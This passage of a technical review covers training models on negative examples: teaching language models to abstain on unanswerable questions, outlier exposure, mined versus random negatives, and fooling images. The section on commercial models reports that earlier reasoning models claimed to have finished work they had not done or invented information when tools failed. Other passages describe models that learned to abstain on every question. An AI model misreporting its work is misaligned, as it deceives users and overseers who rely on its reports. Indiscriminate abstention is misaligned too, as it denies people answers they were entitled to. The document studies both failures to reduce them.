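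Only 12.4% of the easier training questions were unanswerable, and the model rarely abstained. When Zhou and colleagues raised the share to 50%, the model abstained on every question. The rewards may explain this. Suppose that, early in training, the model's answers to answerable questions earn 0.6 on average. With 12.4% unanswerable questions, always answering earns 0.876 × 0.6 = 0.53 per question and always abstaining earns 0.12. With 50%, always answering earns 0.30 and always abstaining earns 0.50. A model that cannot yet tell the two kinds of question apart does best by treating them all alike, and the share of unanswerable questions determines whether answering or abstaining earns more.

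The small model used by Shi and colleagues behaved similarly at 10%, but at 50% it learned to decline unanswerable problems and still solved many of the answerable ones. Missing information may be easier to detect in a short maths problem than in a long document full of dates.

Zhou and colleagues also tested their models on SQuAD 2.0. Before training, the 1.5B model declined to answer 1,266 of 1,531 unanswerable questions but also 1,047 answerable ones, so it was abstaining fairly indiscriminately. After reinforcement learning on the easier TimeQA questions, it declined 11 unanswerable questions and 4 answerable ones. After training on the harder questions, it declined one unanswerable question.

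Fine-tuning without reinforcement learning transferred better in a larger model. A 7B model declined 1,062 of the unanswerable SQuAD questions, up from 193, but its needless abstentions also rose from 19 to 330. Since similar training questions helped under this different method, the dates probably don't explain the failure on their own. Model size and the small share of unanswerable questions may both have contributed.

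### Learning from the model's own failures

A model can also learn to abstain from problems that have an answer but are too hard for it. Like mined negatives, these problems depend on what the current model gets wrong, though they are not strictly negative examples. The "I don't know" project in Wen and colleagues' survey taught this through ordinary fine-tuning. Liang and colleagues report that, in earlier work, teaching models to abstain beyond their knowledge made the remaining answers more accurate but reduced the total number of correct answers.

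*Training Language Models to Fail Gracefully* (Arora, Liu and colleagues, 2026) uses reinforcement learning to teach models to abstain, with a reward of 1 for a correct answer, c for abstaining and 0 for a wrong answer. Hard problems don't need to be labelled, because the model's failures during training identify them. In theory, the model should learn to answer whenever its chance of success exceeds c, but a standard training method with c = 0.4 produced a 1.7-billion-parameter model that abstained on every training problem.

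This can happen because the model solves few problems early on, so abstaining is then the better choice. Once it abstains nearly always, it produces too few correct answers to learn from. A small maze experiment showed how narrow the useful range of rewards can be. A network could head for a distant goal or retreat to a safe square nearby. It stopped going to the safe square when the reward there was 0.1, and went only there when the reward was 0.3 or more. It kept doing some of both only at 0.2, close to its initial success rate, and even then it soon stopped improving.

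Arora and colleagues solved this with a method called GracefulRL. For each problem, it replaces the expected reward with

(1 − c) × log(probability of success) + c × log(1 − probability of error)

The logarithm of a probability falls steeply as the probability approaches zero, so the first term heavily penalizes a very low probability of success. Suppose c is 0.4 and the model succeeds 1% of the time, errs 1% of the time and otherwise abstains. If a softmax over three scores determines these outcomes, the gradient on the score for success is 0.006 with the expected reward and 0.594 with the new objective, about a hundred times larger.

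The new objective keeps the threshold c but allows some attempts below it. If a model solves a problem in a fraction s of its attempts and can change only how often it tries, it should always try when s is at least c. When s is lower, the best rate of trying is (1 − c)/(1 − s). With c = 0.8 and s = 0.1, the model should still try 22% of the time, which gives it a chance to improve.

They trained a single model to work at five levels of caution. They set the level with a sentence at the end of each prompt and changed the reward for abstaining to match. For c = 0, the instruction was to be very optimistic and always attempt an answer. For c = 0.8, it was "Be quite careful and avoid guessing." A user can therefore choose a level of caution without retraining the model.

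On problems from AIME, a difficult American mathematics competition, a 4B model gave wrong answers 79.1% of the time at its most optimistic setting and 8.9% at its most cautious. At the cautious setting, the model abstained on most of the problems it would otherwise have answered wrongly, and its share of correct answers fell by only 3.1 percentage points.

Arora and colleagues compared GracefulRL with a method that trains a model to state its confidence and then withholds answers when that confidence is below a threshold. Across their maths tests, GracefulRL gave more correct answers at the same error rate. The other method sometimes improved the model's confidence estimates while making its answers less accurate. On AIME, its accuracy peaked after about 400 training steps and then declined while calibration kept improving.

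GracefulRL also worked in Minesweeper, where a player uncovers squares and loses on hitting a mine. Abstaining meant reaching the end of the game safely without clearing the board. With c = 0.5, the model lost 6.0% of games, down from 17.0% with no reward for a safe ending. It also cleared the board in 77.4% of games, up from 67.4%, perhaps because safe play left it in better positions.

To test transfer, they ran the maths-trained model on 8,220 questions from *AbstentionBench*. They measured abstention with an F1 score, which combines the share of unanswerable questions the model declined with the share of its abstentions that were appropriate. The score averaged 0.472 at c = 0.2 and 0.677 at c = 0.8, compared with 0.590 for an ordinary instruction-tuned model of the same size.

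The score of 0.677 is not far above the pooled F1 of about 0.62 that a model would get by declining every question, since 44.7% of these questions were unanswerable. GracefulRL also teaches a model to decline answerable questions that are too hard for it, and the benchmark counts those abstentions as mistakes. The result suggests that caution learned on maths carries over to other subjects, but it is only modest evidence that the model can tell which questions have no answer.

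### The missing comparison with random negatives

Liang and colleagues showed that their model needed unanswerable examples, but none of these experiments tests whether those examples need careful design. A direct test would be to train one model on minimally edited problems and another on the same number of garbled or unrelated prompts, then test both on the same new questions.

Shi and colleagues had some of the data needed for such a test. Their five kinds of edit produce problems ranging from one with a subtly missing condition to one that ends in "How?", which is close to a degenerate input. But they trained on all five kinds together and did not compare their effects. Their results for different shares of SUM show how many unanswerable problems a model needs, but not which kinds it needs.

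The same gap affects training on a model's own failures. Arora and colleagues compared ways of learning from those failures, but they did not compare the failures with randomly chosen problems to decline. Random problems would make poor examples, since the model could solve many of them. A comparison with edited problems would be more useful, because failures could teach the model which problems are too hard for it, while edited problems could teach it which have no answer.

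### Impossible tasks in commercial models

OpenAI used a broader version of this training for GPT-5's reasoning model. The *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) explains that earlier reasoning models sometimes claimed to have finished work they hadn't done, or invented information when a tool failed. OpenAI therefore gave the new model tasks that were partly or wholly impossible and rewarded it for admitting that it couldn't complete them. Some were coding tasks with an obstacle the model couldn't remove, such as missing network access. Others involved tools that OpenAI had disabled or made return errors. For the rest, OpenAI removed something essential from the request, such as the image that a question was about.

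These methods are cruder than the edits in SUM. Removing an image requires no search or skilled writing, and it leaves a degenerate input, much like the blank passages in Zhang and colleagues' experiment. But the request still looks natural, because users do forget to attach images and tools do fail.

OpenAI compared the model with its predecessor, o3. The first three rows give the share of responses that misrepresented what the model had done or knew, so lower is better.

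| Test | o3 | GPT-5 reasoning model |
|---|---|---|
| Impossible coding tasks | 47% | 17% |
| Browsing with broken tools | 61% | 11% |
| Questions about charts, with the images removed | 87% | 9% |
| *AbstentionBench*, unanswerable questions declined (higher is better) | 44% | 53% |

The improvement was largest on the missing charts, a test that closely resembles the training. On *AbstentionBench*, which consists mostly of written questions with other kinds of fault, the model's abstention rate was only nine percentage points higher. The two models differ in many other ways, so it is unclear how much of either gain came from the impossible tasks. Without a figure for needless abstentions, it is also unclear whether the model became better at recognising unanswerable questions or just more cautious.

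The smaller models differed more on SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions that do have answers. The small GPT-5 reasoning model answered 22% correctly and 26% wrongly, leaving about half unanswered. Its predecessor, o4-mini, answered 24% correctly and 75% wrongly, so it almost never abstained. The newer model gave slightly fewer correct answers and far fewer wrong ones, much as GracefulRL did on AIME.

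OpenAI's *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (2026) extends the deception tests to conversations resembling ordinary ChatGPT use, mainly to check that a new model has not become much worse. It also reports that in health conversations, GPT-5.4 asked for further details much less often than GPT-5.2 and did worse when a user might have left out something important.

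## Why targeted negative examples teach more than random ones, and when they do not

Targeted negative examples often work better than random ones, but not always. Feng and colleagues found that randomly shortened questions did not protect their models against input reduction, and Hein and colleagues found that random noise did not protect most of their networks against altered noise. But random replacement names worked better for Welbl and colleagues than names found by search, and Jiang and colleagues got worse results from the hardest outliers than from random ones.

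Targeted examples might teach more because they correct the model more strongly, lie close to its errors, reach failures that random sampling misses, or lack surface cues that identify them as negatives. Each explanation fits some of the results but is hard to reconcile with others.

### How strongly one example corrects the model

Training moves each class's score in proportion to the gradient of the loss with respect to that score. When a negative example has a uniform target, the loss is −(1/K) Σ log p_k. Because log p_k = z_k − log Σ exp(z_j), this equals log Σ exp(z_j) − (1/K) Σ z_k, and its gradient is

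∂L/∂z_k = p_k − 1/K

With three classes, an input with a confidence of 0.98 gives a gradient of 0.65 on the top class, almost ten times the 0.07 from an input with a confidence of 0.40. If a search finds inputs of the first kind and random corruption mostly produces the second, the model should learn faster from the mined examples.

Other losses behave differently. Feng and colleagues reward entropy, whose gradient is −p_k(log p_k + H). If the remaining classes share the rest of the probability equally, its size for a top class with probability p is

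p(1 − p) log[(K − 1)p / (1 − p)]

Hein and colleagues penalise the logarithm of the largest probability, p, which gives a gradient of 1 − p on the top class. The table compares the three for K = 3.

| Confidence | Uniform target | Entropy | Log-confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.40 | 0.07 | 0.07 | 0.60 |
| 0.80 | 0.47 | 0.33 | 0.20 |
| 0.98 | 0.65 | 0.09 | 0.02 |
| 0.999 | 0.67 | 0.008 | 0.001 |

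The gradient from the entropy reward is largest at a confidence of about 0.77 and close to zero on extremely confident inputs. In one SNLI example, Feng and colleagues reduced the hypothesis "Two man is dancing on the street" to "dancing", and the model's confidence fell from 0.977 to 0.706. If the other two labels split the remaining probability equally, the gradient on this fragment was 0.33, compared with 0.10 had the confidence stayed at 0.977, so the fall in confidence made the fragment easier to correct.

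Weak gradients are also a poor explanation for the failure of the random control. The entropy term has its own Adam optimiser, which largely cancels the overall size of the gradient, so the updates would have been about as large even if every random fragment had given a gradient ten times smaller. Differences between fragments would still matter, because those with larger gradients would dominate the updates.

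With the log-confidence penalty, the most confident inputs give the weakest training signal. ACET's search raises the network's confidence on each noise image and so weakens the signal from that image. Yet ACET protected networks against altered noise much better than CEDA did, so its advantage must have another source. The weak signal may do little harm because the penalty applies throughout training, so it probably takes effect before the network becomes very confident around noise.

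An extra "none of these" class behaves more like a uniform target. The gradient on the extra class's score has size 1 − p_(K+1), so it is 0.98 for an outlier given a 2% probability of belonging to that class and 0.02 for one given a 98% probability. Gradient size therefore explains outlier mining with an extra class better than it explains ACET.

Wan, Jiang and colleagues (2026) argue in *AOE* that uniform targets push too hard on outliers that resemble a known class. A school bus has much in common with a truck, so there is some reason for a classifier of cats, dogs and trucks to rank "truck" first. Their method instead trains the network towards a softened version of its own prediction, made by dividing the scores by a temperature T that is learned during training. For example, with scores of 6, 1 and 0 and T = 2, the target for the top class is 0.88 and the gradient is 0.11, compared with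 0.66 for a uniform target.

Compared with outlier exposure, this lowered the share of outliers accepted on CIFAR-10 by 2.40 points for near outliers and 2.51 for far ones. On CIFAR-100, the reductions were 0.64 and 9.11 points. Gains should be largest on near outliers, which have the most in common with the known classes, so the CIFAR-100 result does not fit the explanation very well.

### Where the correction takes effect

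A strong correction is useful only if it changes the model's behaviour on the inputs it gets wrong. Suppose that training changes only the last layer, which calculates the scores from a list of features φ(x). One step of size η on a negative example x′ changes the score of class k for another input x by

−η × (p_k(x′) − 1/K) × φ(x′) · φ(x)

Correcting the network on one input changes its output on another by the strength of the correction multiplied by the overlap between the two inputs' features. If the feature vectors have length 1, an overlap of 0.9 passes on 90% of the correction, and an overlap of 0.1 passes on 10%. Static may share few features with a photograph of an unfamiliar animal, so correcting the network on static could barely change its output on the photograph. The formula is only a rough guide, because training normally changes the features too.

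Near outliers should therefore help more when the errors are also near the ordinary data. *LLM as an Algorithmist* (2025) reports that the anomaly detectors it studied already caught distant anomalies, and that most of their errors involved anomalies close to the detector's boundary. Its method alters borderline normal examples to make artificial anomalies near the boundary, then trains a second classifier on them.

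Chen and colleagues give a more formal argument for ATOM. In their model, ordinary data come from a Gaussian distribution with centre μ and standard deviation σ in each of d dimensions. When d is large, nearly all of these points lie in a thin shell about σ√d from μ. The detector accepts every point inside a ball with centre u and radius r.

The test outliers may have any distribution, as long as very few lie within σ√d + σγ + ε√d of μ. Here γ sets the gap between ordinary data and outliers, and ε is the most an attacker can change each coordinate. Classifying points within σ√d + σγ of μ as ordinary and all others as outliers then produces few errors of either kind.

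The difficult part is finding the centre μ to within about σγ. The average of n ordinary examples misses μ by about σ√(d/n), so without outliers the detector needs about d/γ² ordinary examples.

Outliers can improve this estimate if they surround the ordinary data. Chen and colleagues place the informative ones on a sphere centred on μ and somewhat larger than the shell. A slightly smaller ball centred on μ contains none of these outliers, but if it moves off-centre, one side crosses the sphere and takes some in. The learning rule starts from the average of the ordinary examples and searches nearby for the centre whose ball contains the fewest outliers. It needs only about d/γ⁴ ordinary examples. With d = 10,000 and γ² = 10, and ignoring constants and logarithms, the number falls from 1,000 to 100.

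Only some of the outliers in a real collection are informative, so the analysis also covers a mixture. A small fraction ν is informative outliers, an equal fraction is ordinary data included by mistake, and the rest is far outliers. The far outliers fall outside every plausible ball, so they do not help to choose between centres. The misplaced ordinary examples fall inside the correct ball and count as evidence against it. Mining solves both problems by keeping only candidates whose distance from the provisional centre lies within a certain range. The detector then again needs only about d/γ⁴ ordinary examples.

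This proof depends on strong assumptions. Far outliers are useless partly because the detector is a ball, whereas a neural network might learn something from them. The right range of distances depends on where the informative outliers lie, and the theorem shows only that a suitable range exists. The theorem also compares mined outliers with no outliers. Chen and colleagues argue that their learning rule fails on the unfiltered mixture, but another rule might work.

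The proof may also require an enormous number of outliers. The number that suffices grows as exp(Cγ⁴)/(ν²η²), where C is a constant and η describes how evenly the informative outliers cover the sphere. With γ² = 10 and C = 1, the exponential alone is about 10⁴³. If the informative outliers cover the sphere perfectly evenly, about d/(ν²γ²) are enough, or 100,000 in this example with ν = 0.1. The argument for choosing outliers near the boundary is therefore much stronger when they surround the data.

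### Theories of selecting hard examples

More recently, *Why Less is More (Sometimes)* (Dohmatob, Pezeshki and Askari-Hemmat, 2025) gives a theory of selecting training examples in general, based on a linear classifier that separates two classes of Gaussian inputs. An example is hard if it lies close to the boundary of a separate linear model. The two classes can represent ordinary inputs and outliers, although real outliers are far more varied.

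When data are abundant and both the labels and the difficulty judgements are accurate, the hardest examples are provably the best to keep. If the labels follow a wrong rule but the difficulty judgements are still accurate, the easiest examples are the best to keep. In simulations, training on hard examples alone beat training on everything only when data were plentiful and well labelled.

*Hard Way, The Only Way* (Dohmatob, 2026) calculates how many hard examples to keep. With N input dimensions and a much larger number P of correctly labelled examples, it is best to keep about 2N examples near the boundary. The error is then proportional to N/P, compared with √(N/P) when training on all the data with the squared loss. For 40 dimensions and 4,000 examples, the formulas give an error of about 2.4% with all the data and 0.23% with the best 80 examples.

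Those 80 lie in a thin band slightly away from the boundary on each side. Taking the 80 closest to the boundary instead gives an error of 0.27%. Wrong labels cannot be the reason, because the model has none. The squared loss is lowest when the output is exactly 1 or −1 on every example, and a linear model can come closest to this when the chosen examples are all about equally far from the boundary.

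When there are few examples relative to the number of dimensions, the advice reverses. With a perfect measure of difficulty, it is best to keep the easiest 54% of the examples, but with a poor measure it is better to use them all.

The result for hard examples assumes that the judge already knows the true boundary, which is what the classifier is supposed to learn. A developer mining outliers has only the current model's imperfect boundary, so selection may achieve less in practice than the theory shows is possible.

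### Rare failures in a large space

A rough calculation for CIFAR-10 illustrates the coverage problem that Hein and colleagues raise for random noise. ACET searches a region no more than 0.6 wide in each of 3,072 pixel values, which is at most 0.6³⁰⁷², or about 10⁻⁶⁸², of the space of possible images. CEDA trains on about five million noise images in all, far too few to cover that space, so it can succeed only if uncertainty at the sampled points spreads to the points between them.

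On MNIST it evidently did spread, because CEDA resisted altered noise there, even though a region of the same width on MNIST fills only about 10⁻¹⁷⁴ of the space, far too little for random samples to cover. So volume alone can't explain the failure on CIFAR-10.

The direction of the changes explains this better. Suppose a score depends roughly linearly on the pixels, with weights w_i. A search can change every pixel by ε in the direction that raises the score, which raises it by ε Σ|w_i| in total. If the directions are random, most of the effects cancel, and the score typically changes by about ε√(Σw_i²). If all the weights have the same size, the search changes the score √d times as much, where d is the number of pixel values. That is about 55 times for CIFAR-10 and 28 times for MNIST. Random noise therefore rarely tests the combinations of small changes to which the network is most sensitive.

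Blurring may also have contributed, because Hein and colleagues blurred their training noise but the search could put fine patterns back. The altered noise may therefore be a different kind of image from the training noise, rather than a rare example of it. Hein and colleagues note that the test might reveal a network that had adapted too closely to its training noise.

Searching for failures helps less when they are common. If a fraction v of candidates mislead the model, random sampling finds one in about 1/v attempts, which is ten when v is 0.1 but a million when v is one in a million. Welbl and colleagues' small search found a misleading name for 70% of questions, so such names cannot have been very rare. That may be why random names were good enough. Random names also avoided overfitting to one search procedure.

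Random changes can also help well-chosen negatives cover more cases. *NegAS* (2026) detects unfamiliar objects with a model that links images to text, using the names of other objects as negatives. Adding slight random noise to the numerical representations of those names improved detection, and it helped much more on OpenImages, where the names covered the test objects poorly, than on MS-COCO, where coverage was good.

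### Surface cues

A model can reject negative examples without learning what makes them unanswerable. If the examples all come from another source, the model may learn to recognise that source instead. *Predictive Sample Assignment for Semantically Coherent Out-of-Distribution Detection* warns that detectors trained with outliers from another dataset tend to overfit the difference in style between the datasets.

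Language datasets have a similar problem. For example, patterns in SNLI's hypotheses give away many of the labels. Feng and colleagues note that models can also learn to answer many VQA questions with little help from the image. These findings show that models use such cues, but not that removing the cues makes negative examples more useful.

Close pairs remove many cues automatically. Suppose a simple logistic detector estimates the probability q that an input is ordinary from a weighted sum of its features. For an ordinary input x and a negative x′, one training step changes the weights in proportion to

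(1 − q(x)) x − q(x′) x′

If the detector gives both an input x and its negative example x′ a probability of 0.5, the weight update is half of x − x′, so everything the two inputs have in common cancels. If x asks where the Broncos practised and x′ is the same question without "Broncos", a detector that only counts words would change the weight of that one word. If x′ came from an unrelated website, the detector could instead learn from differences in vocabulary, length or punctuation.

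Because the questions in a close pair share their other features, a model can only tell them apart by the edit, which may contain a cue of its own. Zhu and colleagues' generator made a question about Victoria's schools unanswerable by adding "never". If many pairs used that edit, a model could learn to abstain whenever it saw "never". Close pairs therefore need varied edits, and the words used in those edits also need to appear in answerable questions in other pairs.

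The closest evidence to a direct test comes from Hendrycks and colleagues, who found that outlier exposure worked better when they made the outlier text look more like ordinary text. But this change also made the outliers harder to distinguish, so the result doesn't separate the effect of surface cues from the effect of difficulty.

### When the hardest examples have the wrong label

Mining can greatly increase the share of wrong labels. Suppose 2% of an outlier collection really belongs to the ordinary classes. The network accepts 95% of these images as ordinary and also accepts 5% of the true outliers. Of the images it accepts, the share with the wrong label is

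(0.02 × 0.95) / (0.02 × 0.95 + 0.98 × 0.05) = 28%

If training improves the network until it accepts only 1% of true outliers, the share of mislabelled examples among those selected rises to 66%, whereas random selection would keep it at 2%. The hardest examples therefore become less trustworthy as the network improves. With a uniform target, the mislabelled examples also push the network's predictions most strongly, because the network is rightly confident about them.

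Chen and colleagues' results for detectors under attack partly agree with this. The table shows the share of altered outliers that each detector accepted, where q is again the fraction of the hardest candidates that the procedure skips.

| Ordinary data | q = 0 (hardest) | 0.125 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.75 (easiest) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| House numbers | 7.02% | 39.61% | 52.39% | 59.72% | 66.20% |
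| CIFAR-10 | 36.80% | 20.55% | 24.93% | 22.39% | 21.87% |
| CIFAR-100 | 68.32% | 34.66% | 40.37% | 38.72% | 62.66% |

The hardest outliers were by far the best for house numbers but the worst for both CIFAR datasets, and near-duplicates of CIFAR images remain in the collection. On CIFAR-10, the easiest quarter of the outliers was almost as good as the best setting, which is hard to reconcile with the claim that only outliers near the boundary are informative.

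Checking labels would reduce the problem without giving up hard examples. The AGent filter does this imperfectly. It discards pairs that several models answer confidently, and so loses some of the most useful negatives, the pairs on which the models are badly wrong.

### Lost variety and lost accuracy

Selecting only hard examples can leave large parts of the input space unrepresented. Jiang and colleagues showed this for images in clustering experiments, and Chen and colleagues' Gaussian model gives a reason: outliers on only one side of the data reveal little about the other sides.

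*ClusterMine* (2025) found a similar drawback with text labels. Its detectors compare an image with a large set of words, some of which serve as negatives. Pruning the negative words lowered the AUROC for both models tested. The models were not trained on these words, so this is only indirect evidence about training examples.

Negative examples can also make a model worse on ordinary inputs. *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (2025) compared two networks trained to classify CIFAR-10, one normally and one with outlier exposure. Outlier exposure improved the detection of most unfamiliar classes, but it reduced accuracy by over 10% on images of familiar classes whose appearance had changed. The paper attributes the drop to training the network to be uncertain across a large set of inputs.

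The feature-overlap formula suggests that near outliers could make this worse, because they share more features with ordinary images, so correcting the model on them also affects those images more. But this experiment did not compare near with far outliers, and random negatives can also do harm. In Welbl and colleagues' work, random names reduced F1 on answerable SQuAD 2.0 questions more than searched names did.

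### Removing ambiguous examples before training

*Purging the Gray Zone* (An, Lou and colleagues, 2026) teaches language models to say "I don't know" when they lack an answer, and it removes training examples near a boundary instead of selecting them. Earlier methods sorted training questions by whether the model answered them correctly, but a lucky guess can make an unknown answer look known, and a badly formatted reply can make a known answer look unknown.

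The GeoDe method first tests the model on 10,000 questions from TriviaQA, a general knowledge dataset, and records which answers are right. It then trains a linear classifier, or probe, to predict from the model's internal activity whether an answer will be right. The probe's boundary separates questions the model seems able to answer from those it doesn't. GeoDe applies the probe to the remaining training questions and keeps only the quarter farthest from the boundary. Finally, it fine-tunes the model on these questions, training it to answer those the probe predicts it will get right and to respond "I don't know" to the others.

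An and colleagues compared several ways of choosing the questions for Qwen3-8B. The score in the table combines the F1 for answering questions the original model got right with the F1 for abstaining on those it got wrong. Natural Questions was not part of the training.

| Questions used for fine-tuning | TriviaQA | Natural Questions |
|---|---|---|
| Farthest quarter (GeoDe) | 77.6 | 61.6 |
| Middle quarter | 74.6 | 58.4 |
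| Nearest quarter | 73.2 | 58.0 |
| Chosen at random, labelled by correctness | 75.0 | 58.7 |
| Always right or always wrong in ten attempts | 76.2 | 60.0 |

Keeping too few questions also lowered the score. On TriviaQA, it was 68.1 with the farthest 6.25% of questions and 75.4 with the farthest 75%. Gains on other datasets were uneven. On SciQ, a set of science questions, GeoDe raised Llama3-8B's score from 63.5 with random selection to 68.3, but Qwen's only from 59.3 to 59.8.

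These results are weaker evidence against hard negatives than they seem. For the tenth of questions nearest the boundary, the probe's AUROC was below 0.6, so its labels there were little better than chance. The nearest quarter was therefore both hard and badly labelled, and the comparison can't show which mattered. The results fit Dohmatob and colleagues' theoretical finding that easy examples are better when labels are poor, although their theory assumes a consistently wrong labelling rule, not errors concentrated near the boundary.

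The word "hard" also has two meanings here. GeoDe discards questions about which the probe is unsure, whereas input reduction and ACET look for inputs on which the model is confidently wrong. A question the model wrongly seems to know could lie far from the probe's boundary. GeoDe would then keep the question and train the model to give the correct answer, since the question has one.

GeoDe's results on unanswerable questions were mixed. Qwen abstained on 94.5% of questions about invented entities after training on data selected by GeoDe, compared with 78.2% after random selection. On questions with false premises, the rates were 67.6% and 67.5%. An and colleagues suggest that familiar names in the false-premise questions make the model overconfident. These tests contained no answerable questions, so a model could also have scored well by abstaining too often.

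An and colleagues found evidence for this concern in another test, which gave models questions together with passages that contained the answer. The original model was right 71.2% of the time and wrong 28.8%. One version of GeoDe lowered correct answers to 51.5% and wrong ones to 9.2%. Without the filtering step, the same kind of probe gave 67.3% correct and 13.0% wrong, so filtering removed about four correct answers for every wrong one it prevented. In a second version, which reads the model's activity after it has written an answer, filtering raised correct answers from 54.8% to 55.8% and lowered wrong ones from 11.9% to 9.2%.

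## Whether the uncertainty extends to inputs made in other ways

Training on negative examples usually works well when the test examples come from the same procedure, but a model in use may receive bad inputs of any kind. Someone might run the search again on the retrained model or use a different search. Users might also submit photographs and questions unlike any of the training examples, or ask something the model should abstain from answering for a new reason. A fresh run of the same search can find inputs that the model gets wrong even when it handles quite different natural inputs well, so difficulty does not simply rise with distance from the training examples.

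### Running the same search again

Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune (2014), in *Deep Neural Networks are Easily Fooled*, tested whether a network could learn to reject pictures found by an evolutionary algorithm, a form of trial-and-error search. For each class, the algorithm stores the picture that the network has classified with the highest confidence so far. It repeatedly makes a random change to one of the stored pictures, and the altered picture replaces the stored one for any class in which it gets higher confidence. A separate small network draws each picture by calculating every pixel's colour from its position, which tends to produce regular patterns such as stripes and repeated shapes.

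People generally could not recognise the resulting images, which Nguyen and colleagues call fooling images. But after 200 generations, a network for handwritten digits classified them with a median confidence of 99.99%. A network trained on ImageNet, a collection of 1.3 million photographs in 1,000 classes, had a median confidence of 88.1% on images evolved for 5,000 generations. Its median confidence on real photographs that it classified correctly was about the same, at 86.7%.

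Nguyen and colleagues then put fooling images in an extra class, trained a new network on the enlarged dataset, and ran the search against that network. For the digits, they repeated the process until they had fifteen networks. The added images came from both the first and last generations of each search, so some were barely optimised and others highly optimised. The table shows six of the networks.

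| Network | Fooling images in its training data | Median confidence on newly evolved images | Error rate on ordinary digits |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 99.99% | 0.94% |
| 2 | 6,000 | 97.42% | 0.87% |
| 4 | 8,000 | 72.52% | 0.83% |
| 7 | 11,000 | 76.13% | 0.98% |
| 12 | 16,000 | 99.97% | 0.98% |
| 15 | 19,000 | 99.15% | 0.95% |

Many images still reached 99.99% confidence on the second network. Median confidence fell sharply for the fourth and seventh networks, but each time it was above 97% again for the next network. By the fifteenth network, about a quarter of the training images were fooling images, and the search worked almost as well as it had at the start.

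The ImageNet network improved much more. Nguyen and colleagues retrained it once, with 9,000 fooling images in the extra class, and the median confidence on newly evolved images fell from 88.1% to 11.7%. Its error rate on ordinary photographs stayed at 42.6%. The extra class needed to be about seven times as large as an ordinary one, because retraining without this imbalance did not prevent fooling. Overrepresenting the fooling images did not help the digit networks.

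Nguyen and colleagues suspect that generated patterns are easier to tell from photographs than from handwritten digits. A digit is a few simple strokes on a plain background, which the picture generator can imitate more closely than it can a photograph. They also suggest, more generally, that fooling images exist because a classifier divides all possible images among its classes, and the region it assigns to a class may be much larger than the part that real examples occupy. If so, each round of retraining may correct only a small part of that region, leaving many fooling images for the next search to find.

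Later experiments with altered photographs show how much the result depends on repeating the search. In *Evaluating a Simple Retraining Strategy as a Defense Against Adversarial Attacks*, Thakur, Ding and Li (2020) retrained CIFAR-10 networks on 50,000 photographs altered by one of four attack methods. They kept the correct labels, so the training did not teach uncertainty, but the same question applies of whether a network learns to resist a search or only to handle the examples already found.

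| Attack | Images that fooled the original network | Errors on stored altered photographs after retraining | Images that fooled the retrained network in a new attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepFool | 99% | 9.87% | 99% |
| Carlini–Wagner | 100% | 9.20% | 99% |
| Fast gradient sign | 92.82% | 9.76% | 44.72% |
| One fixed pattern added to every image | 82% | 8.91% | 13% |

The retrained networks classified about 90% of the stored photographs correctly, whichever attack had altered them. But when run on the retrained networks, DeepFool and Carlini–Wagner, which optimise each image in many steps, succeeded as often as before, because they can use the retrained network's gradients to find new alterations that fool it. The fast gradient method also uses those gradients but takes only one step, and it became about half as effective.

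*AdvFoolGen* (Ding, Thakur and Li, 2020), another paper by the same researchers, makes the problem look much smaller. It reports that these four attacks fooled a retrained network only 9.87%, 9.2%, 9.76% and 8.91% of the time. Those are exactly the error rates on the stored photographs, so the comparison evidently did not include a new search.

The main experiment in that paper is closer to training on negative examples. Ding and colleagues built a generator that distorts photographs until they lie between recognisable pictures and nonsense. They put 5,000 of these images in an eleventh class and retrained a CIFAR-10 network, which then recognised about 95% of new generated images. The network still did not assign between 27.3% and 58.1% of the images in their attacks to the extra class.

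The rate varied because the images came from different stages of the generator's training. The 95% presumably applies to images from the stages used for retraining. If so, much of what the network had learned did not carry over to images made after a few more rounds of generator training. The images keep some colours and patterns from the original photographs, so a few of the "failures" may have been reasonable answers.

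ACET never trains on the same set of inputs for long, which may be why it resisted new searches around noise much better than these networks resisted new attacks.

### Changing the source of the images

A network that rejects fooling images might have learned to detect that a picture shows nothing, or only to recognise the output of the program that drew it. Nguyen and colleagues tested this with 70 pictures from PicBreeder, a website where visitors choose pictures they like and a program breeds new ones from them. The same kind of generator made these pictures, but nobody had selected them to raise a network's confidence. The retrained ImageNet network put 45 of the 70 in the extra class, although its training had included no pictures like them.

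Nguyen and colleagues conclude that the retrained network had learned features common to everything the generator draws. This is broader than memorising particular patterns, but it is not ideal, because the network was probably rejecting some pictures that it could have labelled sensibly. The PicBreeder pictures were recognisable, and the original network's first guess was often related to the name given by the person who bred the picture.

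The low confidence of 11.7% also comes from only one kind of search. Nguyen and colleagues had fooled the original ImageNet network in two other ways, by evolving each pixel separately and by following the gradient from an almost uniform starting image. The gradient method reached 99.99% confidence. They report no test of the retrained network against either method, and neither produces images in the style of the extra class. In Gupta and colleagues' experiments with damaged sentences, a model trained on one transformation sometimes detected nearly all examples of another and sometimes almost none.

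The uncertainty may partly transfer to inputs made in other ways, because different networks share weaknesses. Nguyen and colleagues evolved images against one network, then tested them on a second with the same design but different random starting weights. The second network gave the same label as the first to 64.4% of the images evolved against ImageNet networks and 46.0% of those evolved against digit networks. Guessing would have matched about 0.1% and 10%. Two ImageNet networks of different designs agreed on about 20%.

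Networks that agreed on a label were usually not equally confident in it. Both ImageNet networks were over 99% sure of the same label for only 6.1% of the images. A fooling image therefore seems to combine features that many networks associate with a class and details that suit one network. Training on such images could correct the network's response to the shared features, but a new search would only need to find new details to fool it again.

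### Unfamiliar objects in photographs

Training on noise barely helped Hein and colleagues' CIFAR-10 network with photographs of unfamiliar objects. Outlier exposure does much better on natural images. *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* examined how widely outlier exposure helps.

In the experiment, training a CIFAR-10 network with a collection of photographs as outliers improved detection for most of the six other datasets tested, including unfamiliar objects, scenes and textures, but not for the handwritten digits of MNIST. The paper suggests this is because digits differ too much from the photographs.

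This failure is surprising because a white digit on a black background looks nothing like a CIFAR-10 photograph, and a network that has learned to reject near outliers might be expected to reject far ones easily. In Mukhoti and colleagues' experiments, training on near outliers did also improve the detection of house numbers. But house numbers are photographs, and a network may process their edges and lighting much as it does those in other photographs. Training on colour photographs may do little to change how the network responds to isolated white strokes.

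The same network also lost accuracy on familiar classes under changed conditions, so its uncertainty had extended to inputs it should have classified. These tests included photographs of the CIFAR-10 classes from two other collections, and CIFAR-10 images with 15 kinds of corruption, such as fog, motion blur and heavy compression, which do not change the correct label.

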